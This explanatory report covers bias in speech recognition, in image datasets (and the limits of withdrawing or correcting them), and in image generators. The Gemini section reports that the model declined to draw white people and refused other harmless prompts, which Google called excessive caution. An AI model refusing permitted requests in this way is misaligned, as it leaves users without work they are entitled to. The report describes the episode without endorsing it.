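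Later tests used other recordings and mostly other systems, so they can't show directly whether the five companies fixed their systems. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a retest, with tests of four of the companies' systems in 2022. The average error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. IBM's system did equally well for Black and white speakers but got 35% of Mexican Americans' words wrong. The smaller gap between Black and white speakers is only weak evidence of progress, because each group had four speakers, who read lists of words aloud.

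*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models that anyone can download, using about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. The table shows the word error rates of six of the models.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
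| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, makes fewer errors for Black speakers than any Whisper model makes for white speakers. It also has the table's largest ratio between the error rates for Black and white speakers, because its error rate for white speakers is so low. Someone who dictates medical notes probably cares most about the number of errors. The ratio matters more when people compete, for example if an employer uses software to score recorded job interviews.

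Newer versions can be worse for a particular group. On Indian-accented English, the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper fell from 17.6% in the small version to 13.2% in the medium one, then rose to 19.0% in large-v3. The largest model often produced words the speaker had not said. For example, it transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

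In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found such reversals across the field. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared the error for a standard American or southern English accent with the error for the accent that had the highest average error. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In the worst reversal, a 2023 model from Meta had an error 65 percentage points higher for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, than an earlier version of Whisper did.

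Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps look larger than they are for most speakers. The systems also come from different companies, and Whisper users did not have to switch to Meta's model. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that the next, larger model will close a gap without anyone working on it.

Two tests of AI models that take spoken questions reached different results. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly when they were asked in a general American voice and 88.1% when they were asked in a Mandarin-accented one. A second commercial product had a gap of 4.8 points. But *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that two other models transcribed every accent tested about equally well, with error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. The results don't directly conflict, because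 the first test scored answers and the second scored transcripts. Both used synthetic voices, and a synthetic accent may be easier to understand than a real one.

### How long repairs took and whom the audits missed

The makers of the gender classifiers repaired them two to six months after the private notice, which was nine to fourteen months after the tests. The products had also been on sale for some time before anyone tested them. In the invented example of releasing now or waiting a year, even a guaranteed repair had to arrive by month 7 for early release to be better for the underrepresented group.

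Other repairs took much longer. In 2022, the Home Office's own tests found differences by sex and race in the police software, and the police were still using it more than three years later. Speech recognition errors have fallen a great deal since 2020, but error rates were still highest for Black Americans in the 2026 tests.

The outcomes differed partly because of who wanted the repair. Academics and newspapers embarrassed the makers of the gender classifiers, and the makers' customers had no reason to prefer the faulty version. The police were customers too, but they wanted the lower threshold because it gave them more leads. The people whom the software wrongly matched had no say and usually no way of knowing.

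Repairs also tend to help the groups that someone has measured, and every audit leaves some groups out. Buolamwini and Gebru included no parliament from Asia or the Americas, although Face++ is a Chinese product. They used the same two gender labels as the products, so they could not measure errors for people who are neither male nor female. NIST's comparison of face searches covers only adults, does not account for age and uses country of birth instead of ethnicity. It leaves out countries with much recent migration, such as the United States and Britain, so it has no separate figures for Black Americans or Black Britons. Grother lists children among the remaining sources of error.

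Developers' own tests have larger gaps. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English benchmarks in the technical reports for the systems they studied, and only 12 accounted for different accents. Every report included standard American English, but three had no evaluations that accounted for different accents.

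## What happened to datasets that were withdrawn or revised

Dataset makers, unlike the companies that repaired their gender classifiers, depend on the people who hold copies to apply a correction. The makers of four well-known datasets each tried a different kind.

| Dataset | Released | Main fault | Correction | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | offensive labels on pictures of people | removed most categories of people | 2019–2021 |
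| Tiny Images | 2008 | slurs used as labels | withdrew the whole dataset | 2020 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 2007 | few faces from many groups | added a warning | 2019 |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | links to illegal images | took it offline, removed the links and reissued it | 2023–2024 |

Only the warning on Labeled Faces in the Wild was mainly about underrepresentation. The other cases are still relevant to early release, because a developer who later improves a dataset's coverage has to get the new version to the same scattered users.

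### ImageNet: removing part of a dataset

ImageNet holds about 14 million web images in nearly 22,000 categories. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, typed each word into search engines and paid online workers to check the resulting images. WordNet includes insults. The makers left out those marked as offensive, but many were unmarked, so ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people included racist and sexist slurs.

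A team that included two of the original makers began reviewing these categories in September 2018, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). In January 2019 the team stopped downloads of everything except a popular subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people. It judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories under review potentially offensive. Some were slurs, and others were ordinary words, such as those for a person's religion or sexual orientation, that could offend when used to label a stranger's photo.

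The team also found labels that can't be judged from a photo, such as "philanthropist." The pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

The team also recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 13,900 pictures from 139 categories, and found that some groups were underrepresented. They proposed a tool that would balance a category by leaving out pictures of the larger group. To stop users from working out how the team had labelled individual pictures, the tool would also drop a tenth of the smaller group. A category with 90 pictures of men and 10 of women would therefore shrink to nine of each, which is probably too few to teach a model much.

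In 2021 ImageNet's makers released a cleaned version with only 158 categories of people and about a million fewer images. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) looked at 65 models trained on some version of the full ImageNet, all from a large public library of image recognition models, and found that only one had used the cleaned version.

Many of the 65 models are older than the cleaned version, so the 20 from 2022 or 2023 are a fairer test. Nineteen of these used data that still had the removed categories. Nine used the 2011 version, which the official site no longer offers, and ten used in-house copies at Google or Microsoft. The 20 models belong to only five families, so they reflect five decisions, four of which were to use data that still had the removed categories.

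The removal was also incomplete. Many images had several labels, so 25,593 images from the removed categories stayed in the dataset under another label. Some "cover girl" pictures now appear under "G-string". The makers also kept the category "rapper", which contained only pictures of Black men.

### Tiny Images: withdrawing everything

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built Tiny Images by searching the web for more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet and collecting 80 million pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the labels included slurs. Birhane was then a PhD student in Dublin, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020).

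The Register, a news site, told MIT about the findings, and MIT took the dataset down the same week. The dataset's makers explained in a statement, reprinted by The Next Web (2020), that they had given up on cleaning it because there were too many pictures to inspect and the pictures were so small that people could hardly recognise what they showed. They wrote that the dataset "will not be put back online" and asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*.

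*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared six datasets that their makers had withdrawn or cut back, and only the makers of Tiny Images told people to stop using theirs. Even so, it found that copies of Tiny Images still circulated and that researchers in universities and companies went on using them.

The withdrawal also raised doubts about CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small image collections drawn from Tiny Images. Both stayed in use. CIFAR-10 did not inherit the slurs because its makers wrote their own labels. But Prabhu and Birhane had also objected that the people in the pictures never gave consent, and relabeling the pictures does not resolve that objection.

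### Labeled Faces in the Wild: adding a warning

Labeled Faces in the Wild is a benchmark for telling whether two photos show the same person. Its makers took the photos from Yahoo News stories and in 2007 presented the collection as varied. It was varied by the standards of the time, because most earlier test photos came from laboratories.

Early programs did too badly on the benchmark to be sold. As accuracy rose, companies began to quote their scores to customers. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found four commercial systems advertised this way, one with 99.88% accuracy. A system with such a score can still have a high error rate for any group that is rare in the test.

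In autumn 2019, when *Labeled Faces in the Wild* had been in use for 12 years, its makers added a warning to its home page that "many groups are not well represented". They also wrote that nobody should use the benchmark to conclude that a program is suitable for commercial use.

Adding a warning to a benchmark takes almost no effort and leaves it available for research. But the makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild had never issued a licence, so the warning on its page has no legal force, and only people who visit the page see it. Other researchers have built at least 20 datasets from Labeled Faces in the Wild, according to Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*. People who download one of those datasets may never see the warning.

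The makers of ImageNet and Labeled Faces in the Wild both took a decade or more to act, but for different reasons. Few people worried about the coverage of a face benchmark until companies could sell face recognition. ImageNet's slurs would have offended people in 2009 too, but Peng and colleagues suggest that researchers raised the problem late because public concern about datasets had grown, critical work had become easier to publish, and people had begun to expect more of dataset makers. If they are right, how soon a dataset is corrected depends partly on whether anyone is rewarded for finding its faults.

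### LAION-5B: repairing and reissuing

LAION-5B, a much larger successor to LAION-400M, contains captions and links for more than 5.8 billion web images. Its problem was illegal content rather than poor coverage, so it is relevant here for how it was repaired. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 working links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2023) announced the same day that it was taking its datasets offline.

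LAION took eight months to repair the dataset. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada keep lists of *hashes*, short codes computed from a file or web address that identify exact copies of it. LAION had already computed hashes for the dataset's images in early 2023, to stop anyone from inserting false images into it. It compared these with more than 16 million hashes from the two organisations and others from Thiel, which meant nobody had to open an image, and removed 2,236 matching links.

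LAION then had to help other people clean their copies. Publishing the 2,236 links would have given readers a directory of illegal images, so LAION (2024) also removed about 65 million other links, to pictures that an automatic filter had rated as very probably unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. Holders of the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete any links missing from the new one, without learning which links were illegal or downloading the whole dataset again.

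This is the most practical of the four corrections, but it removes only images that the organisations already knew about, and only if holders choose to run the comparison. It also doesn't change models that people trained on the old version.

LAION complained that it heard about the findings from a journalist one day before Thiel's report came out, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months. Buolamwini and Gebru, by contrast, gave the makers of the gender classifiers about two months' private notice.

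A dataset's makers could use the same kind of comparison to correct its coverage, by telling people who have copies which records to add, but none of the four corrections added pictures of people missing from the dataset. ImageNet's team considered collecting more pictures, but the tool they proposed only removed them. Deleting records or posting a warning takes much less work than finding new people to include.

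### Hundreds of uses after withdrawal

The best evidence on what withdrawal achieves concerns two datasets that their makers took offline in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million photos of people it labeled celebrities, though many were fairly ordinary people. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus, intended for testing systems that follow a person from one camera to the next. An investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace had shown that the people in both datasets had not consented, and that companies linked to mass surveillance were using the data.

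Peng and colleagues read 946 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, Labeled Faces in the Wild or something built from them. They identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets. For MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, they read a sample of one paper in five and counted how often papers published in 2020, after the withdrawals, had used the data.

| Form in which papers from 2020 used the data | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
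|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Model trained on the dataset | 26 | 0 |
| Total in the sample | 54 | 73 |

Multiplying by five gives about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in a single year. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search missed some papers, some derivatives, and any use by companies that did not publish.

The counts show that taking down the original did not end use of the data. They don't show that hundreds of teams knowingly ignored the withdrawal, because some of the researchers may have begun their work before April 2019. They also don't show how many more would have used the data if it had stayed online.

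### Why the withdrawals failed

**Copies were easy to find.** Luccioni and colleagues note that someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it. At least seven derivative datasets with images from MS-Celeb-1M or DukeMTMC also remained available. One of them, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC. Its makers had cropped people out of the original video, apparently by an automatic process, which takes far less work than filming and labelling new footage. Making derivatives this easily is one of the main benefits of sharing a dataset, but it also makes the dataset hard to withdraw.

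**Deleting a dataset does not change models already trained on it.** Peng and colleagues found 20 code repositories that still offered face recognition models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and such models made up almost half of the dataset's uses in 2020. If a dataset covers a group poorly, models trained on it will keep the resulting errors after the dataset is deleted.

**The makers gave little explanation for the removals.** Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC's lead author apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's rules on research with people, but the dataset's website disappeared without explanation. Neither team asked people to stop using the data. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people asking where they could still get one of the datasets. Two mentioned the privacy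 investigations.

**Licence restrictions often did not carry over to derivatives.** Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M and banned its redistribution. Of 21 repositories with models trained on it, three restricted users to non-commercial work, nine had licences that permitted commercial use, and nine had no licence. The original licence had disappeared with the website, so later users could not easily check it. On one forum, a programmer wrote that everyone assumes data licences do not bind models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues regard such posts as only anecdotal evidence of commercial use.

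Dataset makers who want to do better also often can't tell who has their data. In 42 of 446 cases, Peng and colleagues could not work out which dataset a paper had used, or whether it had used one. They checked 60 papers for a web address where readers could find the data, and only six gave one.

Derivatives can also change how well a dataset covers each group. Five of the 41 were "cleaned" versions of MS-Celeb-1M, made by removing wrongly labelled photos, often a large share of the total. Peng and colleagues ask whether cleaning removes more photos of some groups than of others. If so, a developer who knows the original's coverage would still have to count the photos of each group in the cleaned version.

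### Corrected errors in text datasets

Corrections to text often fail to reach training data too. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for errors that official bodies had already corrected. The European Union publishes corrections to its laws as separate documents, so anyone who copies only the original law copies the mistake. Of the 2,082 errors Gracia could check in EurlexResources, a dataset for training legal models, 1,989 (95.5%) remained. For example, one French text requires people to keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected law requires two.

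Gracia also searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it includes about 12,200 retracted papers. The collection contained no mention of the retraction for 79% of the papers in a checked sample.

In the same study, Gracia tested labelling by showing five language models the wrong and corrected versions of 59 legal passages side by side. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When each version carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. Corrections may therefore work much better if they are attached to every copy of the data. But these labels were in the prompt, so the test does not show that labels in training data would have the same effect.

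None of this concerns bias between groups. There are also reasons for caution: an AI model made almost all the judgments, and Gracia changed the search rule for the legal dataset after it failed a first check and co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. In a further test, a model trained on legal text was no more likely than its base model to prefer the uncorrected passages, so the study doesn't show that models learn these errors from the datasets. The count of missing corrections is more convincing, because Gracia found no correction documents in the parts of the dataset checked for them.

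### Old benchmarks in fairness research

Fairness researchers have trouble replacing their own test data. German Credit, one of the seven datasets that Ceccon and colleagues used, describes customers of a German bank. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that its documentation gives the wrong meaning for codes in eight columns. Anyone who relies on the documentation will mistake tenants for home owners. A statistician traced the original sources and donated a corrected version in 2019, but researchers have widely used the flawed version, which dates from 1994.

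Some errors go unnoticed because users don't know that a dataset has several versions. Iris, a small table of flower measurements that students and researchers have used for decades, circulates in versions with different numbers, so published scores on it are not always comparable.

Researchers tend to choose datasets that earlier papers used, and fairness research relies on a few. Rolf and colleagues used Adult in 2021, as did Ceccon and colleagues in 2025. The choice of dataset can change the conclusion. Leaving women out of the training data mattered in Adult, but leaving non-white people out made no difference in Folktables.

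*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI labs have little incentive to drop a benchmark on which their models do well, but also points out that a benchmark is easier to replace than training data. Anyone can run a new test on existing models at once, whereas new training data helps only after someone retrains the model.

### Proposals for orderly withdrawal

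Luccioni and colleagues want makers who withdraw a dataset to publish a report giving the reasons, the risks of further use, a timetable and a way to appeal. Each dataset would have a permanent identifier, and publishers would check new papers against a central register of changed or withdrawn datasets. The proposal is modeled on the retraction of journal articles, but Gracia found that 53% of a sample of retracted papers were still cited a year or more after retraction.

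Longjohn and colleagues recommend that repositories, the websites that store and share datasets, keep a dataset's page online after the data is removed. Papers with Code, a site that listed datasets and results, did this for Tiny Images, with a notice that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". Peng and colleagues also say that licences should state which derivatives are allowed and whether the terms cover trained models. Some dataset makers told them that more duties would discourage people from doing work that already earns little credit.

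San Joaquin and colleagues propose that outside bodies such as the European Union's AI Office publish lists of benchmarks that people should no longer rely on. This would help when a benchmark's makers have moved on to other work or prefer to leave it in use despite its flaws. A benchmark with repairable faults would get a new version number and a note on how to read past scores.

A register would have to include derivatives to be of much use. In the sample of papers from 2020, only 12 of the 127 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were of the original datasets. A reviewer who checked only for those two would have missed the other 115, unless the authors had named the source of their derivative.

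Researchers and repositories still have few obligations of this kind. In 2024, Longjohn and colleagues found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. Popular repositories such as Zenodo and Mendeley did not review the data they hosted. Hugging Face, another large repository, could issue permanent identifiers, but in one survey 69% of more than 1,800 text datasets there had no specified licence. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises users to question where their data came from at every stage of a project.

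Conferences have begun to ask authors about the data they release. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a legal paper, includes a completed checklist of this kind. Its author had to state whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing anything with a high risk of misuse, such as images scraped from the web. The organisers ask only for "a best faith effort". The question covers only what authors release, so a team that trained a system on DukeMTMC-ReID and released nothing could truthfully answer that it does not apply.

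### Withdrawing a dataset or keeping it for study

Some critics of ImageNet and similar datasets have also warned against making them disappear. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who publicised ImageNet's offensive labels in 2019, argued that people need to be able to study the data behind systems that affect everyday life. Luccioni and Crawford, for example, had to compare the new version of ImageNet with the old one to find the images that its makers had failed to remove.

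Withdrawing a dataset can also remove a way to measure bias. Racial Faces in the Wild, which tests how well face recognition works for different races, uses photos from MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues found that the test was apparently still available by email. Deleting every derivative of MS-Celeb-1M would have destroyed this test, but the people in the photos had not agreed to be part of it.

Whether a dataset should be withdrawn depends on what is wrong with it. Nobody should keep copies of illegal images, and Hamburg's data protection commissioner told LAION that the law required it to delete such data immediately. If people never consented to being in a dataset, each new copy continues the wrong done to them, which is a strong reason to withdraw the dataset from general use.

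Underrepresentation is a different problem, because a dataset with too few dark-skinned faces does harm only when people train or test systems on it without knowing or caring about the gap. Withdrawing it would remove useful data on the groups it covers well without adding any on the groups it underrepresents. It makes more sense to attach a warning, release a fuller version under a new version number and keep the old one for comparison.

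ImageNet's experience suggests that the makers would then have to persuade people to switch. This may be feasible, because a few large organisations trained most of the models that Luccioni and Crawford examined. If Google and Microsoft alone had replaced their in-house copies, ten of the 19 recent models trained on the old categories would have used cleaned data.

Luccioni and colleagues and San Joaquin and colleagues both look for ways to preserve a record of datasets that are too harmful to leave open. San Joaquin and colleagues would also let authorised researchers and legal investigators keep using a withdrawn benchmark. LAION now asks users to state where they work and agree to research use before they download its repaired dataset. Such limits do not bind people who already have an open copy, so they work best when makers impose them from the first day. Makers who expect to correct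 a dataset could also use the sign-up form to collect addresses for sending corrections. However, someone has to maintain the list and answer requests for years, and none of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined was in a shared repository that could take over this work.

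## How AI labs corrected bias in released generative models

OpenAI and Google can correct their image generators for every user at once, which the makers of downloaded datasets cannot do. These generators produce a picture from a written request, or *prompt*.

Bias in an image generator is harder to define than errors in a classifier. A classifier that labels a woman's face "male" is wrong about a real person, but no single picture is the right response to "a doctor". Bias becomes visible only across many pictures, such as when nearly all the doctors are white men. Researchers therefore count how often each group appears when a prompt doesn't specify race or gender. They must also choose what to compare the counts with, such as equal shares for each group, a country's workforce or the world's population.

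### DALL·E 2 and its training data

In April 2022, OpenAI let a small number of trusted users try its image generator DALL·E 2 and published a document on its risks, warning that the model "inherits various biases from its training data". The prompt "a builder" produced only men and "a flight attendant" only women, according to Traylor's *No quick fix*.

OpenAI asked these users to flag problem images and not to share realistic pictures that included faces. By 18 May they had made more than three million images, and the company planned to add up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI believed the limit on sharing faces had been effective. The update's figures don't show whether it reduced bias. Users or filters had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images as possible breaches of the content policy, but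 that policy doesn't prohibit images that may reflect bias, such as a picture of a male builder.

This staged release was more cautious than OpenAI's launch of GPT-3, an earlier text generator. Vetted companies could use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, later said "maybe that should change for future models", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

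OpenAI also found that one of its safety measures, using classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data, had made the bias worse. It compared two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one trained on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full dataset drew more men than women, while the version trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

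Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent, which pointed to the filters as the cause of the bias. OpenAI suggested that the original data might show women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased. The filters were also deliberately strict. They removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that did not break the content policy.

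OpenAI addressed the bias by giving some of the images left after filtering more influence in training. It explained the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the original balance.

For the real dataset, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. It then gave each remaining image the weight

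P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of being "unfiltered", the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Images that resemble the deleted ones therefore count for more. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values.

Reweighting corrected only the bias that the filter had added. The model trained on the unfiltered data was also biased towards male chief executives, and OpenAI called fixing the original data "a difficult sociotechnical task" that it was still studying. Reweighting also can't restore the variety in the deleted pictures.

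The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's document on the risks and testing of its next model, explains that the company relaxed its broad filters on training data and relied more on narrow ones aimed at the worst material. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. Developers who want more representative data may therefore be able to get some of it from images they have already collected and filtered out.

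### Rewriting the prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to more users and introduced a technique meant to make its images of people reflect "the diversity of the world's population". The technique applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving a race or gender. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI found that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

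The twelvefold increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%. Users were also judging whether they saw diversity, which is a much easier test to pass than matching the world's population.

OpenAI's announcement didn't explain the technique. Researchers who experimented with DALL·E 2 noticed that it seemed to add words such as "black" and "female" to prompts, according to a New Scientist report summarised in the AI Incident Database.

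Changing the prompt is a *system-level fix*. It alters what surrounds a model but not the training data or the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. A company can introduce or reverse such a fix quickly, without new pictures or retraining. Traylor reports that some technologists called OpenAI's fix superficial. They were right about how it works, but a teacher who wants varied pictures of scientists mainly cares about what the model produces.

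But the fix did not carry over to DALL·E 3. When OpenAI tested an early version in 2023, the people in its images were mostly white, young and female, which the company described as similar to the biases of DALL·E 2. OpenAI again applied a system-level fix, having ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe more varied people.

Rewriting a prompt to name a race or gender also leaves the model's other associations unchanged. For example, OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 strongly linked traits such as blindness and deafness with particular objects.

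The added words may not work the same way for every group. OpenAI asked for a concert scene with a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist, described as either Asian or African. The word "Asian" tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but "African" had no similar effect.

Early versions of the rewriting sometimes changed details users had asked for. They added people to scenes and gave human features to nonhuman things. OpenAI called this "over-grounding".

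OpenAI also tested a stronger fix than the one it launched. It scored several versions on how well they followed its guidelines for prompts, though the scores are useful only for comparing the versions. The original instructions to ChatGPT scored 60.8 and improved instructions scored 64.0. Adding a second round of rewriting by another language model raised the score to between 75 and 77. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience.

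### Gemini's overcorrection

In early February 2024, Google gave its chat app, Gemini, the ability to generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users had found that it drew black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to, according to *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025). Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* that it also put women or people of colour in pictures of the Pope and sometimes declined to draw white people. Google disabled the feature on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

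The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had wanted a prompt such as "football players" to produce a range of people, but its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the model itself or only the prompts, so it is unclear whether this was a system-level fix like OpenAI's.

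Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company would change its launch process and product policies. Google expected to restore the feature within a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"*, but doing so took about six months.

In August 2024, Google began to restore Gemini's ability to generate images of people for paying users, starting in English. Gemini now used a newer image model, Imagen 3. In *New in Gemini*, Google said it had made technical improvements, built better test sets and had testers try to make the system fail. 9to5Google reported that Gemini still would not generate images of children or realistic images of identifiable people. Free users got the feature back later.

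People disagreed about what the episode revealed. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024). Fortune (2024) interpreted Pichai's memo as an admission that Google had openly favoured ethnic minorities, although in the passage it quoted, Pichai wrote only that some responses had "shown bias". Raghavan presented the false images as a side effect of trying to serve users worldwide.

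One would expect false images like these from a rule that ignores context. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested such a rule on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator that anyone can download. The rule steered pictures towards a random gender and race regardless of the prompt, and it too changed people whose gender or race should have been fixed. Google could therefore have produced its false images without meaning to rewrite history. The refusals to draw white people are harder to explain. Raghavan attributed refusals in general to excessive caution but did not say why prompts for white people had triggered it.

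Both sides of the argument about early release can cite this case. Users found the fault quickly, but any tester who had asked for a picture of a pope could have found it before launch, and OpenAI had published an account of its own trouble with over-grounding four months earlier. Google needed to test more before release, but waiting for more representative training data would not have helped, because the adjustment caused the fault.

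### Diversity without historical errors

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu et al., 2024) measured how much historical accuracy a model loses when its prompts ask for diversity. The researchers asked DALL·E 3 to draw groups of people who took part in real historical events, used a classifier to record which of seven racial groups appeared in each picture, and compared the results with evidence from Wikipedia.

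When the prompt didn't ask for diversity, the model was right about whether a racial group was present 65% of the time. When the prompt asked for people from diverse racial groups, accuracy fell to 57%. The researchers then had a language model look up who had taken part in the event and add the facts to the prompt, which raised accuracy to 69% even though the prompt still asked for diversity. Much of the historical error therefore existed before anyone tried to make the pictures more diverse, and looking up the facts removed some of it.

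Friedrich and colleagues tested whether image generators can distinguish prompts where diversity is appropriate from prompts where it isn't. They wrote 20 prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", and 40 that fix one of them, such as "pope" or "samurai". Most generators rarely got the fixed attributes wrong but produced too narrow a range of people for the open prompts. Adobe's Firefly produced the widest range but made more mistakes on the fixed prompts.

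The best results came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 paired with a language model that first decided which attributes could vary and then wrote varied descriptions into the prompt. This combination beat Firefly on both kinds of prompt. However, the test used only 60 prompts, and another AI model judged the gender and race of the people in the pictures.

Asking for diversity can still make a model overcorrect. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Google's Imagen 4 drew no women in ten pictures of software engineers when given a plain prompt. When the prompt was worded to reduce stereotypes, nine of the ten were women, and the share of white people fell from 100% to 10%. Grok-2, from Elon Musk's xAI, went from drawing no women as chief executives to drawing only women. Ten pictures per prompt are too few to give precise percentages, but the changes are too large to be due to chance.

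Correcting bias also requires a target, which companies usually choose without telling users. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes letting users choose between equal shares, real-world statistics and a mix they specify. If a user wants doctors to match the real profession, a language model looks up the proportions and gives its sources and a confidence level. The system then writes prompts for each group in those proportions. Users can see the choice of target and dispute it, though this doesn't settle which target is fair.

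### Bias across successive models

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL·E 3 with its successor, the image generator built into GPT-4o. The table shows who appeared in images generated from prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person".

| People in the images | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
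| East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian | 7% | 4% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |

The new model drew a wider range of people overall, but the share of Asian people fell, although about half of the world's population lives in East, Southeast and South Asia. OpenAI wrote that its choices might not match the population of any particular region. The new model also made fewer historical errors. On prompts such as "the founding fathers", the people it drew had the expected attributes 97% of the time, up from 92%.

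In the 2025 comparison, DALL·E 3 drew mostly men, though OpenAI had said in 2023 that it tended to draw women. The 2023 description was based on what trial users had asked for, while the 2025 comparison used OpenAI's own test prompts. A company could make a model look biased in either direction by choosing different prompts.

Independent researchers found that newer models drew a much narrower range of people. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) used four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to generate 1,600 pictures each with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. A classifier labelled 97% of the people in the OpenAI model's pictures and 96% of those in the Google model's as white. It labelled no one in the Google model's pictures as Black or Asian.

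Women made up 94% of the people drawn by Google's model and 29% of those drawn by OpenAI's. OpenAI's model drew men 99% of the time when prompted for "a human being" but 28% of the time when prompted for "someone".

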